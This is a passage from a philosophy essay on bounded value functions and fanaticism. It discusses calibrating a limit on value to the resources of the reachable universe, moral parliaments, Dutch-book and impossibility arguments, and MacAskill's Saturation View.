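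A weaker form of the problem remains. On the ratio function, another miserable life in a region almost full of misery still subtracts a quarter of the usual amount. So if the region is equally likely to be full of misery or empty, creating three miserable lives in the first case and one happy life in the second is better than doing nothing. Creating five miserable lives instead of three would be worse than doing nothing. The discount is never greater than a factor of four, but even that is hard to justify to the people who suffer. Tobias Häberli, commenting on Forethought's draft, objects that torture is just as bad for its victim when similar torture has already happened to others.

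A lower limit at this scale also does little to stop small risks of disaster from dominating. With K equal to E and equal limits on good and bad, filling the affectable universe with suffering has a value of −K/2. Removing a one-in-ten-billion risk of that outcome is worth as much as a galaxy of happy lives. The limit protects against threats larger than anything physically possible, but leaves almost all of the weight on possible ones.

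### Equal limits, unequal limits or only an upper one

For each option, the table shows how likely the worst reachable outcome must be for a gamble between it and the best reachable outcome to be no better than extinction. The last column assumes that the same resources can produce ten times as much bad as good. Joint and separate aggregation give the same results because each outcome is either entirely good or entirely bad.

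| Rule, with K equal to E | Worst as bad as the best is good | Worst ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 50% | 9.1% |
| Ratio above zero, no lower limit | 33% | 4.8% |
| Mirrored ratio, equal limits | 50% | 35% |
| Ratio, lower limit ten times the upper | 35% | 9.1% |

Equal limits are easiest to defend if the best and worst reachable outcomes are equally far from zero. The total view's 50% threshold is then unchanged, and a larger amount of good can always outweigh a given amount of suffering. But if suffering can be much more intense than happiness, equal limits remove most of that difference. In the last column, they permit a 35% risk of an outcome ten times as bad as the best is good, which is hard to accept.

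The reasoning behind the original calibration can also support unequal limits. K for goods comes from the greatest attainable good, so the scale for bads should come from the greatest attainable suffering. If that is ten times as large, the lower limit is ten times as far from zero and the risk threshold returns to the total view's 9.1%. But under separate aggregation, these limits mean that no amount of happiness can outweigh more than about 1.1 K of suffering. Forethought is unsure whether this is an objection or a welcome result.

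*The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) may support the second reading. It derives from plausible principles the conclusion that some suffering is so deep that no amount of wellbeing can compensate for it. One key premise is that, for some number of terrible lives, no number of lives barely worse than nothing would be worse. But Mogensen's conclusion concerns how badly individual lives go, while an unequal limit applies to a total. Enough mild harms would pass 1.1 K just as surely as torture would, so the argument supports such a limit only indirectly.

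If value has only an upper limit and aggregation is separate, every miserable life counts in full whatever happens to anyone else. The total view is the only other option in the table with this feature. Forethought's 2025 essay calls views with only an upper limit and separate aggregation perhaps the least implausible of the bounded views, and calls any meaningful lower limit implausible. The 2026 draft instead uses equal upper and lower limits by default, and MacAskill's replies to critics of Forethought's draft still describe the treatment of bads as an open question. The case for having no lower limit is strongest if the amount of possible suffering is certainly finite, because otherwise the least likely disasters can again determine every choice.

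A calibrated function best fits the reasons for having a limit if it has limits on both sides, with a separate scale for each. The lower scale is even harder to estimate than K. Cosmology gives the same number of stars and joules for both scales, but nobody knows how much suffering a joule could support, or how many units of happiness it would take to offset the worst suffering.

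## Whether the bend should move when cosmology changes

Astronomers revise their estimates of the resources a civilisation can reach, so anyone who calibrates a value function to them has to decide whether K should move too. Three rules are possible.

- **Fixed K.** Choose K once, from the best estimate available, and never change it.
- **Share-based K.** In each possible world, let K equal whatever is attainable there, and give every world the same upper limit on value. An outcome's value then depends only on the share of the attainable good that it achieves.
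- **Reset K.** Apply one K to all possible worlds, but change it whenever the estimate of E changes.

If everyone knew E for certain, all three rules would rank attainable outcomes the same way. Their rankings differ when E is uncertain or the estimate changes.

### One choice in two cosmologies

Suppose two cosmologies are equally likely. A civilisation could create S units of good in the small one and a billion times S in the large one. It can prepare for only one of them, and it gains nothing if it prepares for the wrong one. If it prepares for the right one, it secures 10% of the attainable good in the small cosmology, or a millionth of the attainable good in the large one.

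A millionth of a billion S is 1,000 S, so preparing for the large cosmology offers 10,000 times as much good at the same odds. The table gives the value of a correct guess, using the ratio function for every rule except the total view.

| Rule | 10% of the small cosmology | A millionth of the large one | Better preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 0.1 S | 1,000 S | Large |
| Fixed or reset, K = S | 0.091 S | 0.999 S | Large |
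| Fixed or reset, K = a billion S | 0.1 S | 1,000 S | Large |
| Share-based | 9.1% of the limit | 0.0001% of the limit | Small |

With any single K, preparing for the large cosmology is better if the two cosmologies are equally likely, because more good at the same probability always has a higher expected value. The size of K affects only the probability of the large cosmology below which the ranking changes, which is about 8% if K is S and about one in 10,000 if K is a billion S. On the share-based rule, preparing for the small cosmology is better unless its probability is below about one in 91,000.

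The share-based rule gives much worse results when lives are at stake. At equal odds, it ranks saving 1,000 people if the universe is small above saving 100 billion people if it is large. Most of the uncertainty about E comes from digital minds, which raise it from about 10^35 lives to 10^58. Under the rule, saving one person if only biological lives count would matter as much as saving 10^23 people if digital minds count too. If E had no limit, any finite number of lives would be a zero share, so saving them would have no value.

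The rule also needs a fixed date for measuring E. A civilisation that waited a billion years before setting out would lose about a fifth of the reachable galaxies. If it then measured its success against the galaxies it could still reach, it could get a perfect score by filling those, despite the loss.

One could keep a separate K for each world but drop the common limit, so that the first unit of good has the same value everywhere. Preparing for the large cosmology is then better by a factor of about 11,000. But filling a world that can support E units is now worth E/2, which has no upper limit across possible worlds, so fanaticism returns.

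### A fixed K after a large revision

Someone who keeps K fixed avoids these comparisons, but K may no longer fit if the estimate of E changes. For example, K might be set equal to the estimate of E before astronomers discover that E is a billion times larger.

| Share of attainable good | Value if E = K | Value if E = a billion K |
|---|---|---|
| A billionth | 0.000000001 K | 0.5 K |
| 1% | 0.0099 K | 0.9999999 K |
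| All of it | 0.5 K | 0.999999999 K |

Before the discovery, the civilisation should have traded a guaranteed 1% of what it could reach for any chance above 2% of getting all of it. Afterwards, it should refuse the trade if there is even a one-in-five-million risk of ending with nothing, because it now values 1% of what it can reach almost as much as all of it. With a hard cut-off, it would value the two equally.

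Revising E downward does less damage. If E turned out to be a billionth of K, the function would be almost a straight line over everything attainable, so it would rank attainable gambles as the total view does.

Near-indifference is reasonable if value really does level off at K. The discovery is then good news, because a civilisation can get nearly everything worth having from a small part of the universe. The Saturation View supports this response. In Forethought's draft, value has a limit because good experiences can vary only so much, and finding more galaxies does not add to the possible kinds. But someone who chose K only because it matched E can't defend near-indifference this way, since their K was based on an estimate that turned out to be wrong.

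### A K that follows the estimate

Resetting K keeps the function calibrated, but it can reverse preferences between options that the news does not affect. Suppose K is 20 billion galaxies, and a civilisation must choose between 10 billion flourishing galaxies for certain and a 60% chance of 20 billion. Under the ratio function, the sure option has a value of 6.67 billion and the gamble 6 billion, so the sure option is better. A report then raises the estimate of E a billionfold, without changing the prizes or their probabilities. With the new K the function is nearly linear, so the values are about 10 billion and 12 billion, and the gamble is better.

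A civilisation that foresees this will sometimes give up resources to remain ignorant. Suppose the report is due before the choice and is equally likely to raise the estimate or leave it unchanged.

1. Without the report, the civilisation will take the sure option, which has a value of 6.67 billion by its present K.
2. With the report, there is a 50% chance that it will switch to the gamble, which has a value of only 6 billion by its present K.
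3. The expected value of choosing after the report is therefore 6.33 billion.
4. A guaranteed 9.27 billion galaxies also has a value of 6.33 billion, so the civilisation would give up as many as 730 million galaxies to suppress the report.

If K is fixed, it is never worth giving something up to avoid free information, because someone who learns it can always choose as they would have without it. The same is true of the share-based rule, under which the value of an outcome depends on which cosmology is true but not on what anyone believes about cosmology.

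Repeated revisions could also make a civilisation lose resources for no benefit. After revising its estimate of reachable resources upward, it would pay a small fee to exchange the sure option for the gamble. If a later measurement brought the estimate back down before the gamble was settled, it would pay a second fee to reverse the exchange, and would end up with the option it started with and two fees fewer resources.

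The civilisation can protect itself by committing now to today's K, but that means adopting a fixed K in place of the reset rule. It has a reason to do this as soon as it adopts the reset rule, because by today's standards any later change to K can only make later choices worse.

### Which estimate to use

A fixed K has to come from a single number, but the evidence supports a wide distribution for E. The mean of that distribution is infinite, so we can't use it to set K. A percentile works as long as it falls below the cases where E has no limit, and it corresponds to the same E whether we count lives or orders of magnitude.

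The next table uses the rough distribution given earlier, with probability spread evenly over the orders of magnitude in each range. In this example, E turns out to be 10^58 lives, and a civilisation can trade a guaranteed 1% of E for a gamble on all of it.

| K set at | K, in lives | Largest risk of ending with nothing that is worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 10^33 | 1 in 10^23 |
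| Median | 10^53 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 75th percentile | 10^62 | 99% |
| 90th percentile | 10^90 | 99% |

The total view also permits a 99% risk, and even a perfectly calibrated K would permit 98%, so setting K too high makes little difference in gambles like this one. Setting K too low can multiply the required chance of success by as much as E/K, which is 100,000 if K is at the median and E is 10^58.

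This favours a high percentile, but a high K also gives more weight to improbable cosmologies. Suppose a civilisation can prepare either for the cases in which E is at most 10^62 lives (75% probability) or for those in which E is above 10^90 (about 10%). It fills E if it prepares for the right cases and achieves nothing otherwise. With K at the median, preparing for the likelier cases has an expected value of 0.24 K, and preparing for the others 0.10 K. With K at the 90th percentile, preparing for the likelier cases is worth only about 10^−30 K, so the civilisation should prepare for the others, which means preparing for very cold computers and untested physics.

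No percentile avoids both problems. The median suits the more likely cases but leads to excessive caution if E proves large. Anyone who worries mainly about that caution should choose a higher percentile and accept choices closer to those of the total view.

One could also average the functions for every possible K, weighted by probability. If all of them have the same upper limit, the average value of an outcome is roughly the probability that E is smaller than that outcome. So 10^47 lives have about 35% of the maximum value and 10^62 lives about 75%. A guaranteed 10^47 lives would then rank above a 45% chance of 10^62. This is far more cautious than using the median K would be if E were known to be 10^62. If the functions instead give one extra life the same value, those with the largest K dominate the average, and a 2% chance that K is infinite removes the limit. So the average depends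 on how one compares the functions as well as on the probabilities.

### What the 1920s suggest

The same difficulty arises when someone is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to average the values that different theories assign. Forethought's 2025 essay gives equal credence to three theories: one with no limit on value, one with only an upper limit, and one with both upper and lower limits. If all three assign 0 to extinction and 1 to the best feasible future, Common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the unlimited theory and 0.8 on each of the others. Its average is about 0.53, which makes it as good as a 53% chance of the best feasible future and a 47% chance of extinction.

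That average depends on treating the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important in every theory. Each theory's value function has an arbitrary unit, so one could instead make the gap between the worst and best futures equal across theories, or do the same for the typical spread of value across possible outcomes, an approach called variance normalisation.

Forethought rejects the methods based on the best or worst feasible future because they make the unlimited theory's weight depend on the size of the affectable universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On the unlimited theory, this made the best feasible future over a billion times better. Setting that future's value equal to 1 again would have reduced the value of every benefit of known size by the same factor.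 Forethought calls it absurd that someone comparing a thousand lives saved with some other moral aim would then have had to give the unlimited theory less than a billionth of its former weight, just because there were more galaxies.

The argument applies to the share-based rule, which gives the best attainable outcome the same value in every cosmology. Once the size of the universe is known, dividing all values by a billion does not change their ranking. The rule causes problems when the size is uncertain, or when benefits to others must be weighed against something whose value the rule does not scale down, such as a promise or one's own interests. An astronomer who followed the rule in 1915 and was unsure whether other galaxies existed would have acted almost as though the Milky Way were the whole universe.

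Resetting K is easier to defend, because the first unit of good keeps its value. Saving a thousand people would have been worth as much in 1930 as in 1915. But someone who had set K at one galaxy would have preferred half the Milky Way for certain to a 60% chance of all of it, and would have reversed that preference on learning about other galaxies, even though neither option involved them. That reversal is hard to justify, though it is a less serious problem than dividing the value of lives by a billion.

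Keeping K at one galaxy would have been worse. One per cent of the affectable universe is about 200 million galaxies, so someone with that K should now refuse to give up a guaranteed 1% for a gamble that yields all of it but has a one-in-100-million chance of yielding nothing.

Cosmologists' picture of the universe changed again after the 1920s. For much of the twentieth century, many expected gravity to keep slowing the expansion. If it slowed without reversing, there would be no limit to how far a civilisation could travel. The discovery in 1998 that the expansion is accelerating made E finite again, though the limit on travel could disappear if dark energy fades. A fixed K chosen in any of these periods would look badly placed in another.

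Forethought prefers methods that do not depend on the size of the universe. One such method compares theories in pairs. The unlimited theory and the theory with only an upper limit both count suffering in full, so one can equate their units of suffering. The two limited theories agree about good futures, so one can equate their upper limits. Linking the comparisons gives the unlimited theory the largest stakes.

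The choice of method can change which option is preferred. Forethought compares a safer option with a riskier one. The safer option has a 90% chance of Common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The riskier option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Equating the gap between extinction and the best future makes the riskier option far worse than extinction. Variance normalisation slightly favours the safer option, and the pairwise method strongly favours the riskier one.

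If someone who is not fully confident in a calibrated function gives the total view any weight and averages the two, the result has no upper limit, because the sum of a bounded function and an unbounded one is unbounded. Fanaticism then returns, however small the weight. Avoiding it requires a method that does not average values.

### Tom and Eve

One such method is the moral parliament, proposed by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and one acts on the result. Wei Dai noticed in 2014 that delegates might trade influence across possible universes, and illustrated this with a deal between two people.

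Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the far future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who mostly cares about the near future. Both think there is an even chance that the universe can support only 10^120 computing operations and an even chance that it can support at least 3^^^3, which is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe is small, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is large.

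Eve expects to gain $450,000. Tom expects to lose the same amount, but he would pay far more for a slightly better chance of a good future in the large universe. Both are better off by their own standards before they learn which universe they live in.

Delegates in a moral parliament would make similar deals. Those who care about the total amount of good would trade their votes in small universes for more votes in large ones. Physics now suggests that we live in a small universe by this standard, so delegates who care little about the far future would control the parliament. Dai still cared about the far future and asked whether that was a mistake. No such deal took place, but some decision theories recommend acting as one would have agreed to act before learning the facts.

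Commenters raised several objections:

- A parliament that can make deals could settle on one goal that takes later discoveries into account, instead of giving votes away unconditionally. The reply was that both sides would still want Eve's delegates to have more power if the universe turned out to be small.
- One of the parties may be unable to keep the bargain. In a large universe, a person might have to make huge sacrifices for the far future, and the strain could make them less effective for years. If they couldn't keep their promise in that case, they owe nothing in the small one.
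- Ordinary reasoning may already explain the change. A philanthropist who divides money equally between present needs and the far future should give more to the far future on learning that it could be larger, and less on learning that it must be smaller. No imaginary deal is necessary.
- A parliament that decides only the next action will miss beneficial trades over time, while one that decides everything in advance must also plan for changes in its members' moral beliefs.
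- The parliament may simply be the wrong model. Dai became more sceptical of it, but pointed out that banning trades has a cost too. One might then choose an option that every theory one takes seriously considers no better than some alternative, and that some consider worse.

The objection about ordinary reasoning explains why spending shifts, but not why Tom's delegates should lose nearly all their influence. The objection about broken promises applies only to people who would break their promises. So neither objection defeats the argument in general.

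Philosophers have written little about the problem. In *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, richard_ngo (2019) asked for work on the model, and Dai replied that the problem was a central open one for moral parliaments and for moral uncertainty in general. John Maxwell suggested separating the two differences between Tom and Eve by having one delegate for each combination of altruism or egoism with patience or impatience. He suspected that similar problems might reappear in another form, and they would, because a patient altruist and a patient egoist still disagree about how much a larger universe matters.

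A calibrated function changes which deals Tom should accept. Suppose each dollar raises the chance of filling the attainable universe by the same amount whether that universe is small or large. Tom should then accept Eve's terms only if filling the large universe is more than ten times as good as filling the small one. On the total view it is vastly better, so he should accept. But if Tom uses the ratio function with K equal to the small universe's resources, filling the small universe has a value of K/2 and filling the large one has a value of almost K. Filling the large one is then about twice as good, so he should refuse unless Eve offers more than $500,000. On the share-based rule the two are equally good, and he should refuse anything under $1 million.

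This gives a calibrated function an advantage unrelated to muggers. Someone who uses it can care a great deal about the universe we seem to live in, even though a vastly larger one was once a serious possibility. In the later post *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the imaginary deal, and looks for value beyond our universe instead. For example, our universe might be a simulation inside one with far more computing power, and our descendants might find a way to influence that larger universe. With K near E, influencing it would be worth at most about twice as much as filling our own, so a tiny chance of success would not outweigh everything else.

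The advantage depends on where K is. *Universes can specialize*, a 2026 post about cooperation between universes, mentions deals that give people more power wherever more is at stake by their own standards. Such a deal could also cover our actual uncertainty about whether digital minds have wellbeing. With K at the median of 10^53 lives, if digital minds have no wellbeing, E is around 10^35 lives and filling the universe has a value of 10^35. If they do, E is around 10^58 and filling it has a value of almost 10^53. Tom would then give up his whole fortune in the first case for one extra cent in the second. He would refuse only if K were below about 10^43, and with K that low he would be almost indifferent between 1% of a digital future and all of it.

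## Whether the choice of scale is justified or arbitrary

A civilisation from Earth could reach about 20 billion galaxies, but it isn't obvious why that number should affect how much a happy life counts. One argument for linking the two has three premises.

1. Within the range of good that our civilisation could create, equal amounts should count about equally.
2. A small chance of a payoff larger than anyone could create should not decide what we do.
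3. If the total view has to change, the change should be as small as possible.

Premise 1 rules out a K far below E. If K were 10^21 lives, for example, the ratio function would give 10^23 lives 99% of the maximum value, and the rest of the reachable universe would add almost no value.

Premise 2 rules out a K far above E. The rough distribution given earlier has a 2% chance that E has no finite limit. If K were 10^1000 lives, preparing for that case could be worth up to 2 × 10^998, while filling a universe of the median size would be worth only 10^53. Every large choice would then depend on the case with the least evidence behind it. If K is 10^53, preparing for the unlimited case is worth at most 0.02 K, while filling the median universe is worth 0.5 K.

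Premise 3 supports bending the value function over more drastic changes, because bending it doesn't change the probabilities and still ranks outcomes that are certain in the same order as the total view. Together, the premises imply that K is near E.

### What we can reach and what is good

The natural defence of premise 1, that one happy life is as good as another, applies equally to lives beyond our reach, so it supports a function that is linear everywhere.

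How far we can travel depends on our position and our technology. Suppose engineers prove that no probe can exceed a tenth of light speed, which cuts the number of reachable galaxies from 20 billion to 20 million. Someone who set K before the proof would value 20 million flourishing galaxies at about a thousandth of the maximum, while someone who set it afterwards would value them at half. It is hard to see how a proof about engines could change how much those galaxies matter.

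Sandberg and Manheim partly answer this by arguing that ethics compares possible choices, and that the value of a choice depends only on what it changes. They therefore set aside "Boltzmann brains", minds that random fluctuations might assemble long after the stars have died, because nothing we do now affects how many there will be. This is a good reason to leave unreachable lives out of the total, but it does not show that an extra galaxy would matter less if it turned out that we could reach it.

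A better reply is to leave goodness unlimited and treat the bounded function only as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Two civilisations with different horizons could then follow different rules without disagreeing about how good anything is. People who define amounts of value by gambles, as Forethought's 2025 essay does, can't give this reply. It also makes calibration one of several rules for handling remote possibilities, so calibration has to be defended against the others.

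### Whether the limit does any work

Premise 2 may be unnecessary. If known physics is right, no payoff exceeds E, so the total view already has a greatest attainable value. A hard cut-off at E would rank every attainable gamble as the total view does. A smooth function would change some rankings, which is a drawback according to premise 1. The limit therefore seems useful only if known physics is wrong.

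Sandberg and Manheim give two reasons to doubt that physics is wrong in the relevant way. New theories have usually refined old ones instead of discarding them, and they have tended to tighten the limits on what can happen. Relativity and quantum mechanics, for instance, both rule out things that classical mechanics allowed. But Sandberg and Manheim concede that physics could be wrong in this way, so one still needs a way to handle the possibility.

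The limit also matters within known physics. E could be anywhere from 10^35 to 10^93 lives, and the larger figure would dominate an unbounded calculation.

The main competing rule is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. The table compares this rule, using a threshold of one in ten billion and no limit on value, with the ratio function with K set to 10^35 lives.

| Case | Ignoring small probabilities | Calibrated function |
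|---|---|---|
| The devil offers ten times as many lives for each 0.1% fall in probability | Stop after about 23,000 trades, with a one in ten billion chance of winning | Stop after 38 trades, with a 96% chance |
| A beer buys a one in a quadrillion chance of saving 10^16 lives | Refuse | Accept |
| Each of a billion people can cheaply cut the risk of extinction by one part in 100 billion | Nobody acts | Everyone acts, and the risk falls by one percentage point |
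| There is a 2% chance that the attainable good has no finite limit | That chance decides everything | That chance is worth at most 2% of the limit |

Ignoring small probabilities gives the more attractive answer only in the beer case. It does not protect against unlimited payoffs that are unlikely but not improbable enough to ignore, and fading dark energy may be one of these. It also lets the devil take his victim down to the threshold below which probabilities are ignored.

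The rule also gives no reason to make some free improvements. Suppose a shipowner can fit a valve that costs nothing and would save the crew in a one-in-a-trillion accident. If the owner ignores the accident, fitting the valve is no better than leaving it off. Russell points out that this violates the Sure Thing Principle, on which, if two options are equally good unless some event happens, the better option given that event is better overall. A bounded function satisfies the principle because it gives every possibility its full probability.

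The limit makes a difference, but most of its advantages in the table come from having any limit at all, and the answers would be much the same if K were ten thousand times larger.

### Formal arguments for a limit

Several arguments are meant to show that any rational value function is bounded. In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee constructed a "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss, against anyone whose value function is unbounded. In a simplified version, someone bets on successive tosses of a fair coin until it first lands tails. On toss n, the bettor wins 2^n units of value on heads and loses 2^n − 1 on tails, so each bet has an expected gain of half a unit.

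| First tails | Won on earlier tosses | Lost on this toss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Toss 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| Toss 10 | 1,022 | 1,023 | −1 |

Someone who agrees to the infinite series will lose one unit no matter when the first tails comes, and the chance that it never comes is zero. If value has a limit, the series must end, because the prizes would eventually have to be worth more than that limit.

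Although nobody will ever face infinitely many bets, McGee thought it would be surprising if a sound standard of rational choice worked only because we make finitely many choices.

Paul Christiano's 2022 impossibility results do not rely on a series of bets. If there is an endless sequence of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before, then a coin toss between the next prize and nothing is always better than the current prize.

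1. Let a gamble give the first prize with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on.
2. Replace each prize with a coin toss between the next prize and nothing. Every replacement is an improvement, so the new gamble should be better.
3. The new gamble gives the second prize with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. It is the old gamble with the first prize replaced by nothing, so it should be worse.

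Escaping the contradiction requires denying either that the ladder is endless or that a gamble improves when every one of its outcomes improves.

Russell derives a bounded function from a principle similar to Wilkinson's principle about research. Under Russell's principle, if one option is at least as good as another given every possible answer to some question, it is at least as good before anyone knows the answer. Without this principle, a plan to take a gamble only if further information favours it can be worse than refusing the gamble outright, which seems absurd. Combined with the other standard axioms, the principle leads to maximising the expectation of a bounded function.

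None of these arguments sets a specific limit. A ladder that starts at one life and more than doubles in value at each step can have at most 36 steps if the limit is 10^11 lives, 116 if it is 10^35 and 308 if it is 10^93. The proof requires only that the number of steps be finite, as it is in all three cases.

The arguments don't require much caution either. With the limit at 10^35, a bettor can accept the first 115 coin bets. They will almost certainly lose one unit, in return for a one in 4 × 10^34 chance of winning about 8 × 10^34. This avoids the guaranteed loss, but few people would call it sensible. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* defends bounded functions more for their conceptual clarity than for their use in real decisions.

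### Where intuition puts the limit

MacAskill remarked in 2025 that people who believe in an upper limit on value usually base this on common-sense intuitions, which support a limit far below cosmic scale. He thought a Common-sense utopia within our solar system would already be more than halfway to that limit.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article on priorities for the long-term future, compares a guaranteed Common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.1% chance of some better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. It reports the intuition that no future is good enough to justify the gamble. If that is right, the limit on value is at most a thousand times the value of the utopia. The reachable universe has room for about 10^22 such societies, so this limit is less than one part in 10^18 of what E would suggest.

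This is awkward for anyone who wants K near E, because intuitions about gambles are the main reason for rejecting fanaticism, and the same kind of intuition is also a reason to reject premise 1.

One response is to distrust the intuition that a Common-sense utopia is close to the best future. Forethought's 2025 essay compares this intuition to the way people expect one more achievement to make their lives nearly perfect, then raise their standards once they have it. The inhabitants of a Common-sense utopia might likewise see enormous room for improvement.

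The example also combines a large prize with a risk of killing everyone now alive. Suppose instead that our society is safe and we are choosing a fleet to send to distant, empty stars. One fleet will certainly found a single utopia. Another has a 0.1% chance of founding a billion and will otherwise fail without hurting anyone. Choosing the second fleet seems much less reckless than risking extinction. If it is the better choice, the limit on value is more than a thousand times the value of one utopia, and some of the resistance to the original gamble comes from concern for existing people.

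This only loosens the bound. If the second fleet's chance of success were one in a trillion and its target were 10^22 stars, its expected number of utopias would be ten billion, yet many people would send the first fleet. A calibrated function with K at E favours the second. Its defenders must say that intuition is wrong here but reliable when a mugger promises more than physics allows. Both cases involve numbers that nobody can imagine, so the defenders need some other reason to trust only the second intuition.

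### The Saturation View

A limit would be less arbitrary if the nature of good things explained why further amounts of them add less value. The Saturation View, which MacAskill developed with Christian Tarsney, offers such an explanation. It starts from the problem that, if digital minds are possible, a civilisation that maximises total wellbeing should find whichever life gives the most wellbeing per unit of resources and copy it everywhere.

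Forethought's draft compares two worlds with the same vast population. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Many people think Variety is better, but two common principles imply that Homogeneity is better.

1. Raise every life in Variety to the level of the best one. This is better for almost everyone and worse for nobody, so the world improves.
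2. The improved world has exactly the same levels of wellbeing as Homogeneity. If only the levels matter, the two are equally good.
3. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

MacAskill rejects the idea that only levels matter. He points out that someone offered an extremely long life would probably choose many kinds of wonderful experience over endless repetition of the best moment, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. He also compares experiences to works of art, where Michelangelo's *David* seems to have a value that its thousandth replica lacks.

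The view arranges kinds of experience on a map, with similar kinds close together. Each experience adds to its own place and to the places nearby, and each place has a limit. The draft illustrates this with a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells are for experiences with substantial wellbeing or suffering, and the centre cell is for those that are barely good or barely bad.

- An experience in an outer cell spreads its wellbeing equally over that cell and every cell touching it, including diagonally. This makes four cells for a corner and six for the middle of a side.
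- An experience in the centre cell counts only there.
- A cell that receives x units of wellbeing adds x/(1 + x) to the value of the world, so no cell can add more than 1.
- Suffering follows the same rules on its own grid, and one subtracts the result.

Suppose a world has good experiences of 3 and 5 units in one corner, a good experience of 6 units in a side cell next to it, and a 4-unit experience of suffering in another corner. The first two together put 2 units into each of four cells. The third puts 1 unit into each of six cells, including those four. Four cells therefore receive 3 units, worth 0.75 each, and two receive 1 unit, worth 0.5 each, which gives 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. The suffering puts 1 unit into each of four cells, which subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2. The world has a value of 4 − 2 = 2.

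The next table shows how variety affects value in this model as total wellbeing grows.

| Total wellbeing | All in one side cell | Divided equally among the eight outer cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 1.71 | 1.85 |
| 24 | 4.80 | 6.38 |
| 240 | 5.85 | 8.64 |
| 2,400 | 5.99 | 8.96 |
| Limit | 6 | 9 |

When there is little wellbeing, variety hardly matters. With a great deal of it, a world of copies cannot get past 6, while a varied world can approach 9. A world of barely good experiences cannot get past 1, however many it contains, so the view avoids the standard Repugnant Conclusion. (If the theory counts experiences and not whole lives, it still ranks some huge populations very highly even though each person's joys barely outweigh their sufferings.)

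MacAskill argues that this gives a principled point to stop trading with the devil. Each trade multiplies wellbeing by ten, but eventually the extra wellbeing can only come from near-copies of experiences that already exist in abundance. In the nine-cell world, someone who starts with 24 units divided equally would accept three trades that each lower the chance of winning by 0.1%, but would refuse the fourth, which raises the prize's value only from 8.996 to 8.9996.

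This explanation doesn't depend on how far anyone can travel, so it avoids the objection to premise 1 but doesn't guarantee that the limit is anywhere near E. MacAskill suggests that coming close to the maximum would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. In one of his illustrations, it takes trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to bring a single kind halfway to its limit. Multiplying the two numbers gives 10^60 experiences. If each lasts a few seconds, that is about 10^51 lives, surprisingly close to the median estimate of 10^53 for E. But these figures are illustrations, and nobody knows how to count kinds of experience, so the limit could be far above or below E.

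The full theory also has more adjustable parts than a calibrated function. Someone using it must decide what counts as a kind, how far apart kinds are, how widely each experience spreads, how sharply returns diminish and how much each region of the map can contribute. MacAskill says these choices need not correspond to independent facts about similarity. He is willing to make them partly because they produce plausible verdicts, such as avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. The theory therefore gives a reason for having a limit but leaves its size to judgement.

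It also depends on an intuition that some people don't have. In his replies to critics of Forethought's draft, MacAskill accepts that the view will not persuade anyone who thinks Homogeneity is best. Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes particular people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill answers that anyone who thinks art or nature has value of its own must accept trade-offs like this. He adds that choosing a varied life also makes some of one's moments worse than they could have been.

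Another critic argues that in an infinite universe every kind of experience may already exist infinitely many times, so nothing we do could add any value. Forethought's draft accepts that we may live in such a universe. MacAskill leans towards measuring wellbeing with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities. On this approach, another good experience would still improve the world, though only by an infinitely small amount.

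### Limits in minds and in human concern

Sandberg and Manheim look for a limit in the minds that compare values. They argue that a value must affect some choice, and that a physical mind can represent and compare only finitely many amounts. A short notation can express huge numbers, but it cannot also represent every smaller number exactly, so a mind using it could not make some comparisons.

Sandberg and Manheim apply the same reasoning to probabilities. In their example, Robert turns down a certain dollar for a 10^−100 chance of $100 billion. A bank statement, newspaper reports and the word of everyone he knows might together favour his having won by odds of 10^50 to 1, but that would be far too little to overcome his initial doubt. He would therefore be paying for something he could never rationally believe had happened. They conclude that decisions should ignore probabilities too low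 for any possible evidence to overcome.

This may not follow, because an event can benefit people who will never know about it. The proposed minimum probability is also far too low to rule out the offers of ordinary Pascal's muggers. Sandberg and Manheim generously allow evidence with odds as high as the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe, about 10^(4 × 10^122) to 1. Pascal thought his mugger had a one in 10^16 chance of paying, which is well within that range. The argument supports a limit on value, but one so high that it would make no practical difference to the total view.

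The limit would be much lower if it were based on human concern. People may care strongly about the 150 or so others they can know well and much less about each additional stranger. A society that sets common aims by bargaining might care about roughly as many people as it has members, which for the whole world is now eight billion. A limit at that scale would stop most muggers, and it fits the fact that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of people affected.

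A limit of eight billion lives would make a future of 10^35 people worth no more than the present population. Someone who had based the limit on the world's population in 1800 would have chosen about one billion, but population growth since then has not made each stranger's life matter more. The same objection applies to a limit calibrated to the resources a civilisation can reach, which is based on astronomy instead of a population count. One can avoid the objection by saying that the function describes only what a particular person or society wants, but then it gives no reason for anyone else to adopt the same limit.

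### The case for accepting fanaticism

Those who accept fanaticism can say that it was a mistake to look for a limit, because ordinary morality already takes small chances seriously. Russell describes Kayla, who misses her mother's birthday because of a slight cough. The cough is almost certainly an allergy, but there is a small chance that it is COVID-19 and that she would infect her grandfather. If the stakes can justify a sacrifice that is probably pointless, the fanatic sees no principled point at which the chance becomes too small to justify one.

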